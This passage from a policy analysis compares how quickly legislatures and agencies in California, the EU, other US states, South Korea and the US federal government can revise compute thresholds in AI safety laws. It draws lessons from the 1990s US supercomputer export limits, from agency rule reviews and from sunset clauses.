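The department is also an odd choice for this task. Its existing duties include approving and overseeing the state's own information technology projects. Developers send reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models used internally to a different body, the Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but it must restrict the risk summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. The office's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, the same day as the department's first recommendations,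 so the department may have to write its recommendations without that summary.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 in a push for stronger rules, asked for advice on at least four possible amendments to the state's AI safety laws. They concerned outside inspectors, independent checks on developers' reports, shutdown switches and incident reporting, but not the compute threshold.

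### The power that California gave up

California came close to letting an agency change the number. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 53, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required a state agency to issue binding regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 requires only a report by 1 January 2027.

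However, the agency could have changed only the compute threshold, not the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have added almost no models, because on Heim and Koessler's figures a run of that size cost far less than $100 million and would still have failed the cost test. The agency could therefore have raised the compute threshold effectively, but lowering it would have had little effect, and a law about fixed dangers needs a threshold that can be effectively lowered.

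Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it focused on the largest models and ignored how people used them, but he also wrote that "adaptability is critical" in regulating a new technology. The expert group he then appointed recommended in June 2025 that policymakers be able to update the numbers and replace the metrics.

An earlier version of SB 53 followed part of this advice by letting California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a pre-hearing analysis for members, lists the change among several made "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups opposed the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. The committee also notes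 that more efficient training may reduce the compute a dangerous model needs.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York and Illinois, whose laws Ziosi and colleagues describe as inspired by SB 53, also put 10^26 in their statutes. An agency can't change a number in a statute unless the legislature gives it that power, so changing it in either state ordinarily requires a new law. New York's legislature has already amended the RAISE Act once this way, before the act took effect.

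State constitutions let legislatures act quickly if their members agree. New York bills must be on members' desks in final form for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor waives the wait. Illinois requires each house to read a bill on three different days. A bill that passes there after 31 May can't take effect until the following June, unless three-fifths of each house vote for an earlier date.

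South Korea's legislature left the number to a presidential decree, so the president and cabinet can change it without a parliamentary vote. The government normally gives at least 40 days' public notice of a new decree, and a decree takes effect 20 days after publication unless it sets another date. These periods total about two months. The procedure is faster than the usual European one and involves less outside control.

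### What a US federal agency could do

The president can change a number in an executive order by signing another order. President Biden's 2023 order on AI let the Commerce Department adjust the order's 10^26 threshold, but his successor rescinded the whole order. A federal statute would last longer, and Congress would have to decide whether to let an agency amend the threshold.

An agency with that power would usually have to follow notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, considers them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a "major" rule, which includes any with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The process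 therefore takes at least about two months for an ordinary rule and three or four for a major one. White House review of significant rules can add up to 90 days. An agency can skip some of these steps if it shows "good cause", such as an emergency, though courts accept this sparingly.

Companies might argue that Congress can't delegate the power to decide whom a law covers, because the non-delegation doctrine bars it from handing its legislative power to anyone else. In practice, courts allow a delegation if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court confirmed this approach, six to three, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

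The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue into it, and the FCC, the federal communications regulator, resets that percentage every quarter. Congress never set a maximum. The challengers wanted the Court to require one, because the payments work much like a tax. The majority refused, holding that the statute limited the FCC clearly enough by defining the fund's purpose and whom it should serve.

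This is encouraging for a revisable compute threshold, since the FCC also keeps changing its percentage to meet a purpose set by statute. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court had accepted a delegation with harsher consequences. It upheld a law that lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, which makes possessing the drug a crime. If Congress told the Commerce Department to keep the threshold low enough to catch models capable of a listed set of serious harms, the statute would probably pass the same test. A statute that let the department choose whatever number seemed appropriate would be easier to attack, particularly before the three justices who dissented in 2025.

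### Who interprets the definition

Judges would also have to decide how much weight to give the agency's reading of the law. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, under a rule from the *Chevron* case of 1984. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

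*Loper Bright* left an exception for laws that expressly give an agency the power to define a term. A court then checks only that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. One of the Court's examples was a law requiring companies to report nuclear defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. An AI law could give an agency the same kind of power.

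An agency's power to set or change the number would therefore depend on how Congress wrote the definition. Suppose Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, "or another amount that the Secretary of Commerce sets by regulation" for a stated purpose. The Secretary could change the number, and courts would review the choice much as the D.C. Circuit reviewed the FCC's proxy for competition in *WorldCom*. If Congress wrote only "more than 10^25" and gave the Secretary a general power to issue rules to carry out the law, the Secretary could not change the number. If it wrote only "a highly advanced model", the Secretary could publish a number as guidance, but a company could ask a judge to decide what "highly advanced" meant.

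A very broad use of the power could also conflict with *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. A tenfold cut in the threshold would probably be safe if the statute plainly allowed it. An agency that relied on a vague clause to extend heavy duties to thousands of companies would be much more vulnerable to challenge. State law, not these federal doctrines, governs how a state legislature divides power with its own agencies.

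### The bills in Congress

At least three federal proposals competed in late 2026: the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House; a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz; and a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. The public argument was mostly about who could stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt deployment, while Anthropic's draft would leave that to a federal judge, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

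There was much less discussion of who could change the definitions. Changing the 10^25 figure in Anthropic's draft would probably take another act of Congress, since regulators would have so little power to write rules. Charlie Bullock thought the FRONTIER Act was stronger on this point, but a general power to write rules would not let an agency change a number in the statute unless the bill expressly allowed it.

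This matters more for a federal law than a state one, because the federal proposals could also displace state rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it and never revisited the subject, California's yearly review could still recommend a better threshold, but the state would have few duties left for that threshold to trigger.

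### Speed, expertise and control

One argument for delegation is speed. The Commission needs about four months from a finished draft to change the number, while an ordinary California bill needs about a year from the department's report. An agency can also act on a small, dull question that a legislature would leave until something went wrong. And because developers above the threshold report their compute totals to the Commission, it already sees some of the evidence for changing the number.

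However, who has to obey the law depends on the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 at the end of 2026 would raise the number of models above it from 24 to 77. Companies can fairly ask that elected politicians take responsibility for a change that large. They can also ask for notice. An agency could give notice by applying a new threshold only to later training runs, but the demand for political responsibility is harder to meet.

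In the EU, the Parliament and the Council can each block the Commission's act or revoke its delegated power. Congress can't copy this arrangement because the Supreme Court, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), struck down a procedure that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Congress can still overturn an agency's rule, but only if both houses pass a resolution and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Presidents seldom sign resolutions that overturn their own administration's rules.

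Critics of delegation also worry that regulated companies will capture the agency, and there is some reason for this in Europe. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. But experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so a change that suits companies isn't necessarily bad.

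Legislatures face the same pressure. The amendments to SB 53 that removed the Attorney General's power also raised the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Agencies face more scrutiny in one respect, because they must publish reasons that a court can examine, while a legislature can choose a threshold of 10^26 operations without giving any.

Delegation to an agency seems better for a threshold that only triggers notification and testing, since a wrong number does limited damage and the agency can correct it. The case for delegation weakens as the duties grow heavier. For a law with continuing outside review or a power to block models, legislators could reasonably keep more control, for example by letting an agency move the threshold only between 10^24 and 10^26, and only after finding that the compute needed for a stated level of ability has changed. Such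 limits would also help the law survive a non-delegation challenge. These provisions would have to cover every part of the definition, because a fixed test such as SB 1047's $100 million training cost could cancel the effect of changing the number.

A power to amend a threshold may go unused. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, but the omnibus entered into force in July with the threshold unchanged.

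The table gives the shortest time each route normally allows once someone has drafted a new number. The legislative minimums are short because constitutions set few waiting periods. Most of the delay comes from getting a majority to take up the question and agree.

| Route | Who decides | Main steps | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, for 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Expert consultation, usually four weeks of public comment, three-month objection period | About 4 months; 7 with an extension; under 2 if both institutions waive |
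| EU guidelines, for 10^23 | Commission | Revised guidelines | None fixed |
| EU amending law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Review by national parliaments, agreement on a text, publication | More than 8 weeks |
| California, ordinary bill | Legislature and governor | Passage by both houses, signature, wait until 1 January | About 4 months if timed well; a year from a January report |
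| California, urgency bill | Two-thirds of each house, and governor | 30-day wait, passage, signature | About 1 month |
| California under SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with approval from a board | Usual state procedure of 45 days' comment and up to 30 working days' legal review, plus board approval | About 3 months |
| New York statute | Legislature and governor | Three legislative days in final form, passage, signature | Days |
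| Illinois statute | Legislature and governor | Readings on three days in each house, passage, signature | Weeks; the following June if passed after 31 May without a three-fifths vote |
| South Korean decree | President and cabinet | 40 days' notice, cabinet approval, publication | About 2 months |
| US executive order | President | Signature | 1 day |
| US agency rule, if a statute expressly allows it | Agency, subject to court review | Proposal, comments, final rule, 30-day or 60-day wait | About 2 months; 3 or 4 for a major rule |
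| US federal statute | Congress and president | Passage by both houses, signature | None fixed |

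## How long do revisions take in practice?

The minimum times in the law leave out most of the work of a revision, which is noticing that a number is out of date and agreeing on a better one. In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant, with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, edited a book about what they called the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Marchant argued that this happens because many laws assume technology will stay the same, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them were becoming slower.

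The AI Act is often used as an example, since the Commission proposed it in April 2021 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Uuk (2026) gives a different account in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. He agrees that the first draft had a gap, because it regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not address models with thousands of uses. But the Future of Life Institute, where he works, and others pointed this out in a consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Slovenia raised the question that November, when it chaired the Council, and France pressed it through 2022. By late 2022 the member states had agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems. Parliament added a tiered scheme in June 2023, and the final deal followed in December.

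Uuk is persuasive about the negotiation, but legislators could adapt then because the text was still open. The same history suggests that adaptation is slower once a text closes. The December 2023 deal contained the 10^25 threshold, the duties attached to it began in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. If 10^25 was the right figure for some fixed ability on the day of the deal, and the compute needed for that ability fell threefold a year, the threshold would have been about 6 times too high when the duties began and 19 times too high when fines became possible. The Commission could have amended it, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to doing so.

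Uuk also points to an AI Office with more than 125 staff, a panel of 60 independent experts, and a code of practice that the Office can update without amending the law. These should help the EU notice when the threshold is wrong, but the Commission still has to decide to change it.

### A limit on computer exports

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on exports of supercomputers, which can help a foreign government design nuclear weapons or break codes. From the early 1990s, officials expressed the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures the speed of a machine, while a compute threshold counts all the operations in a training run. But in both cases regulators used computing power as a proxy for a danger they could not measure directly, in a field that was changing quickly.

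In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and relaxed the limits on computer exports to most of them. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. After the change, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

Congress then slowed further changes. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern, such as China, India or Russia. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

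The table uses the Commerce Department's dates where it published them, and otherwise the dates given to Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). From 1995 on, it shows the limits for the countries of concern.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Notification limit in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | None |
| 1994 | 1,500 | None |
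| October 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | 2,000 from 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | 6,500 from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | 12,500 from 14 August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 from 28 February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 from 20 March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 from 5 March 2002 |

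The licence limit rose almost a thousandfold over ten years, roughly doubling every year, and the government still struggled to keep up. AI is changing faster, since even the low end of the main estimates has the compute needed for a given capability falling threefold a year.

The six-month wait shows how a revised limit can be out of date by the time it takes effect. The administration raised the notification limit three times under that rule, and each time it had announced the next increase by the day the previous one took effect. The limit of 12,500 began on 14 August 2000, eleven days after officials announced that 28,000 would replace it. The limit of 28,000 then lasted 20 days.

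Congress cut the wait from 180 days to 60 in October 2000. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) shows that the increase the President reported on 31 August 2000 took 180 days to apply, while the one he reported on 19 January 2001 took 60. The licence limits could change faster because Congress had not applied the wait to them. Officials announced new limits on 1 February 2000, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put them into the regulations in March.

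### Quick decisions on thin evidence

For a few years, the US government revised a technical limit on computer exports about every six months. In *High Performance Computers* (2001), the Commerce Department promised to review the limits twice a year while it looked for a better measure to escape "continuous review cycles". This pace was possible because US law exempts export rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure.

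Revising the limits quickly meant justifying them less thoroughly. Congress required the President to show, for each increase, whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. In *Export Controls* (December 2000), GAO judged the justifications for both of that year's increases inadequate, partly because they covered individual computers and ignored clusters of many ordinary machines linked together. Other countries could already assemble clusters that exceeded the new limits.

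The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 fared worse. It began with a letter from an industry coalition in August 2001. Defence officials told GAO that industry representatives had predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would come close to 190,000 MTOPS, would flood the market by early 2002. The President's report listed ten companies as makers of such servers. When GAO contacted them for *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was producing any, and several others had no plans to. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

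The export officials' forecast was wrong, even though it looked only a few months ahead and they could have checked it by calling ten companies. Regulators who revise a compute threshold will need harder forecasts, about models that do not exist yet, and like the export officials they will rely on the industry for much of their information.

All seven revisions between 1993 and 2002 raised the export limit on computers, and companies lobbied for each increase because it let them sell more. By contrast, an AI threshold meant to catch a fixed danger has to fall as methods improve. Most companies have less reason to ask for that, although Anthropic has done so. The export record is therefore good evidence that officials can raise a limit quickly, but weak evidence that they could lower one.

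### When no number works any more

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford. They asked what has to be true for any limit to make sense. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer restated the conditions three years later in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*:

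- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them people can solve these problems badly or not at all.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue such problems.
- The computers have features that let governments control them effectively.

Under these conditions, the limit has to be above the speed of machines too common to control and below the speed that the dangerous applications require. In 1995 Goodman and his colleagues put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many American military applications ran at about 7,000, or at 10,000 and above. The range was already narrow, and if common machines became fast enough for the dangerous applications, no workable limit would remain.

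The researchers used six factors to judge whether governments could control a machine, including its size, its price, the number sold and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They assumed that control was lost about two years after a machine went on open sale, because by then customers would be replacing it and the maker would no longer know where the old one went. GAO criticised this part of the study because it offered no data for its conclusion and only vague cut-offs. For example, the number of machines at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study also didn't examine what countries of concern could do with the computers, though the departments had asked for that. The Department of Energy finished such an assessment for nuclear weapons in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits changed.

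Despite its thin data, the test is useful for AI because it identifies a failure that faster revision cannot fix. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, and a regulator has enough staff to monitor only the developers who use more than 10^24. Any threshold between those figures works. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after about two years any threshold low enough to catch the ability will also cover more developers than the regulator can monitor, however promptly it amends the number. More staff would let the regulator use a lower threshold, so how long a compute rule can last depends partly on the regulator's budget.

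In 2002, the State and Defense Departments disagreed about whether the export limit on high-performance computers still worked. The State Department told GAO that governments could no longer control high-performance computing effectively, because countries could link smaller machines together. The Defense Department had concluded the previous October that a cluster did not match a single powerful computer.

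### Replacing the measure

Changing the threshold in US export controls on computers took months, but replacing MTOPS, the measure it was set in, took more than a decade. A group contributing to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) judged fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. In 1995 the Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a Washington think tank all recommended dropping it. GAO objected that MTOPS depended on the speed of the processor and ignored how quickly a computer fetched data from memory or passed it between processors.

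President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 to 207.

A panel of experts agreed in 2004 on a replacement for the old measure of computer performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, approved it in December 2005. The Commerce Department put it into force on 24 April 2006 with a Federal Register notice, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The notice cites the growth of clusters, the difficulty of calculating the old measure, and its failure to rank modern computers properly as reasons for the change.

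The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if it uses vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it does not. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", or trillions of operations per second after weighting. A computer without vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and one with them at about 0.83 trillion. The measure was better, but in its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other limits they considered, because they had not recorded their steps. Of the 29 computers the department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would have needed no licence at the new limit.

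The two changes divide the delay differently:

| | Limit raised to 190,000 MTOPS | MTOPS replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Industry letter, August 2001 | Stanford study, November 1995 |
| Decision | Report to Congress, 28 December 2001 | Wassenaar agreement, December 2005 |
| In force | 5 March 2002 | 24 April 2006 |
| Time to decide | About 4 months | About 10 years |
| Time to apply | About 2 months | About 4 months |

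Revision was slow in the second case because officials had no agreed alternative and some people in the debate preferred a flawed measure to none. Critics had published their objections years earlier, and the legal procedure was not the obstacle. Compute thresholds could face the same delay if compute spent after training becomes a large part of what makes a model dangerous. The Commission could probably replace 10^25 with 10^24 within a year if it chose to, but agreeing on a different quantity to measure could take far longer.

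The United States also took time to act on some changes after international agreement. The Wassenaar countries raised their own limit in December 2002, and the United States adopted the change a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The Wassenaar countries raised the new limit in December 2009. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, which quotes the American rule, the President sent Congress the required report in February 2011, so the 60-day wait began 14 months after the agreement.

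### How often agencies revise at all

The export limits may be unusual, because companies wanted the changes and Congress watched closely. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for a general pattern by searching for American programmes, mostly in health, safety and the environment, that reopened existing rules as knowledge improved. They found 32 that agencies or others had reported. To count as "planned adaptation", a programme needed a prior commitment to review the rule afresh and an organised effort to gather new evidence for the review.

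Five of the 32 qualified. More than half dropped out at the first step because McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they had changed nothing substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the others changed rules without collecting evidence about their effects, or collected evidence but left the rules unchanged. The highway safety agency, for instance, did a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

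Presidents of both parties ordered agencies to review old rules, starting with Jimmy Carter in 1978. Only George H. W. Bush's 90-day review of 1992 left a public account of its results, and a senior Republican adviser on regulation struggled to name specific changes that came from it. In a later scheme, members of the public nominated 71 rules for reconsideration. The White House budget office selected 23 of these for the agencies to defend in writing, and by 2004 it had apparently abandoned the effort.

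McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why agencies seldom revise their rules. People may resent complying with a rule that an agency might soon soften, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. Some officials said that their budgets barely covered new rules. Companies and campaigners seldom press for bad rules to be reopened, perhaps because companies value stability and campaigners expect to be outspent in a second fight.

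McCray and colleagues call their survey preliminary, and they found cases partly by asking around, so other working programmes may exist. Still, agencies have often promised reviews and sometimes performed them, but have more rarely changed the rule afterwards. This pattern is directly relevant to California, where the law requires a yearly review of the 10^26 threshold and leaves any change to the legislature.

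In all five successful programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. The clearest case is aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and a different agency certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after the cargo doors of some DC-10 airliners failed in flight. The board has since made well over 10,000 safety recommendations, and the authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. By contrast, the export officials in 2001 took their evidence from the companies that had asked for the change.

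### Five-yearly reviews that took ten or thirty

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the most developed of the five programmes, which sets limits on six common air pollutants. It is also the best test of whether a deadline is enough, because in 1977 Congress required the agency to review each limit every five years, beginning in 1980. Agency scientists summarise the evidence, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit.

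The EPA has often missed the five-year review schedule set by law, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. It revised its limit on fine particles in 1987, 1997 and 2006, about every ten years. It set its limit on lead in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years, although the five-year schedule applied for about 28 of them. After a court ordered a review, the agency cut the limit to a tenth of the old figure.

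The reviews still led the EPA to replace its proxy as well as its number, which few other programmes did. The agency at first measured all the dust and smoke in the air. When research showed that smaller particles did more harm, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues credit the change partly to the link between the policy and new research. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that scheduled reviews create demand for such work, since few people will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed.

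They also suggest that a period longer than five years might be adequate, given the pace of the science. That is reasonable for air pollution, because the harm a given particle does to the lungs stays the same while scientists learn about it. A compute threshold has a second source of error, because it would drift even if the regulator understood it perfectly on the first day.

### Ordinary rules, and one that was never finished

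Ordinary federal rules take years to write. In 2009 GAO examined 16 rules and found that agencies took about four years on average to develop and issue them, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it studied 58 workplace safety standards issued since 1981, which took more than seven years on average. These were often complex new rules that companies fought, and an agency with express permission to change one number should be quicker. But companies also have reason to fight over who falls under an AI law, so a controversial revision could still take years.

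President Biden's order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on large training runs. The department ran a pilot survey in early 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report quarterly on planned training runs above 10^26 operations. The comment period closed in October. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

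The department did not complete the procedure in the almost fifteen months between the order and its end, even though the order already contained a number. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, 10^26 would have become about four times too high in that time. More seriously, the delay left the rule unfinished at the election. An agency can revise a threshold only if it still has the task when a revision is needed, and a slow procedure makes that less certain.

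### Setting the delay against the drift

A threshold that was right when regulators gathered their evidence becomes ten times too high in about 2.1 years if the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, and in 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. The delay to compare with these figures is longer than the revision lag alone, because each new number also has to last until the next one replaces it. The oldest evidence a threshold ever rests on is

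a = noticing + deciding and applying + time until the next change

and the threshold stays within a tenfold error if the yearly fall in compute is less than 10^(12/a), with a in months. The table assumes that regulators need six months to notice a shift and gather the evidence. For the rest it uses the durations of real cases, or the legal minimum where no case exists.

| Route | Noticing | Deciding and applying | Until the next change | Oldest evidence | Fastest yearly fall it can handle |
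|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export limit as changed in 2001–02, repeated every six months | 6 months | 7 | 6 | 19 | 4.3 times |
| EU delegated act every year | 6 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 3.5 times |
| California's yearly report and an ordinary bill | 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 2.5 times |
| US agency rule at GAO's average, begun again at once | 6 | 48 | 48 | 102 | 1.3 times |

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the first two routes are fast enough. California's is slightly too slow even if its legislature acts on every yearly report, because its threshold would be about 16 times too high just before each change. An ordinary agency rule is too slow at any rate of decline that researchers consider likely. A five-yearly review would also be too slow, even if it always ran on time, because it can keep up with at most a 1.6-fold fall each year.

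The EU's row is the most generous because it is based on four months from a finished draft and on the Commission acting every year, though the Commission has not yet acted at all. If the Commission continued to take as long as it has since December 2023, the EU's route would fall below California's.

None of the routes is fast enough for a sixfold yearly fall. With a yearly delegated act, the threshold would be about 27 times too high just before each change. If the Commission acted every six months, the oldest evidence would be 16 months old and the route could handle a 5.6-fold yearly fall, just short of sixfold. Cutting the noticing stage from six months to three as well would raise that to 8.4-fold. The Commission can do this without changing the law, for instance by testing models regularly instead of waiting for a complaint. Earlier evidence and a willingness to act on it would matter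 more than shorter procedures, since the three-month objection period is already one of the smaller parts of the total delay.

These figures accept a tenfold error and assume steady drift, so a stricter tolerance or a sudden advance in methods would leave less time.

None of the procedures described here would be fast enough at the higher estimates of drift. A tenfold yearly fall leaves twelve months between the first sign of a shift and the day the new threshold applies. At MIRI's weighted average of about 60-fold a year, that leaves less than seven months, and Parliament and the Council may take six of them to decide whether to object.

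## Do expiry dates and self-adjusting thresholds keep a rule current?

Amending a threshold always requires someone to start the process, and officials often don't. Lawmakers can plan for this when they write the rule. A sunset clause makes the rule expire on a set date unless they renew it. A self-adjusting threshold changes without a new decision, following a formula tied to, for example, the size of the economy or of the largest training run.

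### What exactly expires

If a sunset clause covers a whole law, developers' duties end when the law expires. If it covers only the compute threshold, the effect depends on the rest of the law. Without its 10^25 threshold, the EU would still have its test of high-impact capabilities, and the Commission could still designate models one at a time. California defines a frontier model by its compute, so without the 10^26 threshold nobody could tell which models the law covered.

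Lawmakers can also put an expiry date on the power to amend a rule. *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority* favours this for transfers of constitutional authority, on the grounds that an expiry date would allow a full evaluation of the transferred power and reduce the risk of abuse. For a compute threshold, this could be counterproductive, because the threshold would stay in force after the power to correct it quickly had expired. The EU mostly avoids this problem because the Commission's power renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

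### The case for temporary laws

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if nobody acts. That default matters a great deal because passing any law is hard.

Expiry dates are an old idea. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the *Federalist Papers*. He argued that it would require legislators to debate the need for an army again and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that the opposition could use each vote to alert the public.

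Gersen adds that lawmakers know more at renewal than at the start, so deciding in stages is more likely to produce a good policy. This helps most when the first decision is likely to be wrong. Gersen also argues that people tend to overestimate new or vivid dangers and that politicians can rarely resist the pressure to respond. A temporary law lets them act at once without committing themselves for decades.

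His last reason is that companies often know more than legislators and may hide information that hurts their case. If companies have to come back for a renewal, legislators can punish those that misled them. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a project in stages and can abandon it if it disappoints.

Compute thresholds fit this argument well. Legislators chose 10^26 before any model in use had reached it, and they depend on developers for most of what they know about training compute. But Gersen also warns that if the first decision was right, a sunset only forces another round of voting and gives opponents an easy chance to end the law. Legislators may also examine a law less carefully because they expect to see it again.

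The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás connects sunset clauses with experimental legislation, in which lawmakers try a rule on a small scale for a fixed period to learn how well it works. She suggests this approach for new technologies when regulators are unsure which rules are best. But she makes an exception when the uncertainty is about risks to public health or safety, as it is for most compute thresholds.

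A report for ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, similarly defines a federal agency's rule as experimental if the agency adopts it expressly to produce information for a more permanent decision. By that definition, a legislature could experiment by setting a threshold of 10^25 for three years to collect test results on models between 10^25 and 10^26. A three-year expiry date alone would not produce this evidence.

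### What happened to laws with expiry dates

In the late 1970s, many American states passed sunset laws that abolished agencies or regulations unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. According to Gersen, the laws quickly fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. He cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought the states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. But a study of Tennessee found that legislators reviewed agencies more.

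Kysar (2011) concludes that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Experience with the sunset laws of the 1970s supports this conclusion, but those laws covered whole agencies, and checking whether a single compute threshold still works is a much smaller job.

American export law shows how routine renewal can become. Congress passed the Export Control Act in 1949 and had renewed it seven times by 1965, largely without amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2010 report *The Export Administration Act*. This may have been reasonable, since the Soviet threat had changed little. When relations with the Soviet Union improved in the late 1960s, Congress replaced the law with a less restrictive one. But a compute threshold that legislators renewed seven times without change would almost certainly be badly out of date.

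A rule that lapses can also stay lapsed for a long time. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. It let the ban expire in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent, and had not restored it two decades later. By contrast, Congress renewed most of the expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001.

### The export law that kept lapsing

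The computer export limits that the government raised so often in the 1990s rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had an expiry date. Congress repeatedly missed it:

| Period | Legal basis for US export controls |
|---|---|
| Until September 1990 | Export Administration Act |
| September 1990 to 1993 | Emergency powers |
| 1993 to August 1994 | The act, under two temporary extensions |
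| August 1994 to November 2000 | Emergency powers |
| November 2000 to August 2001 | The act, under another extension |
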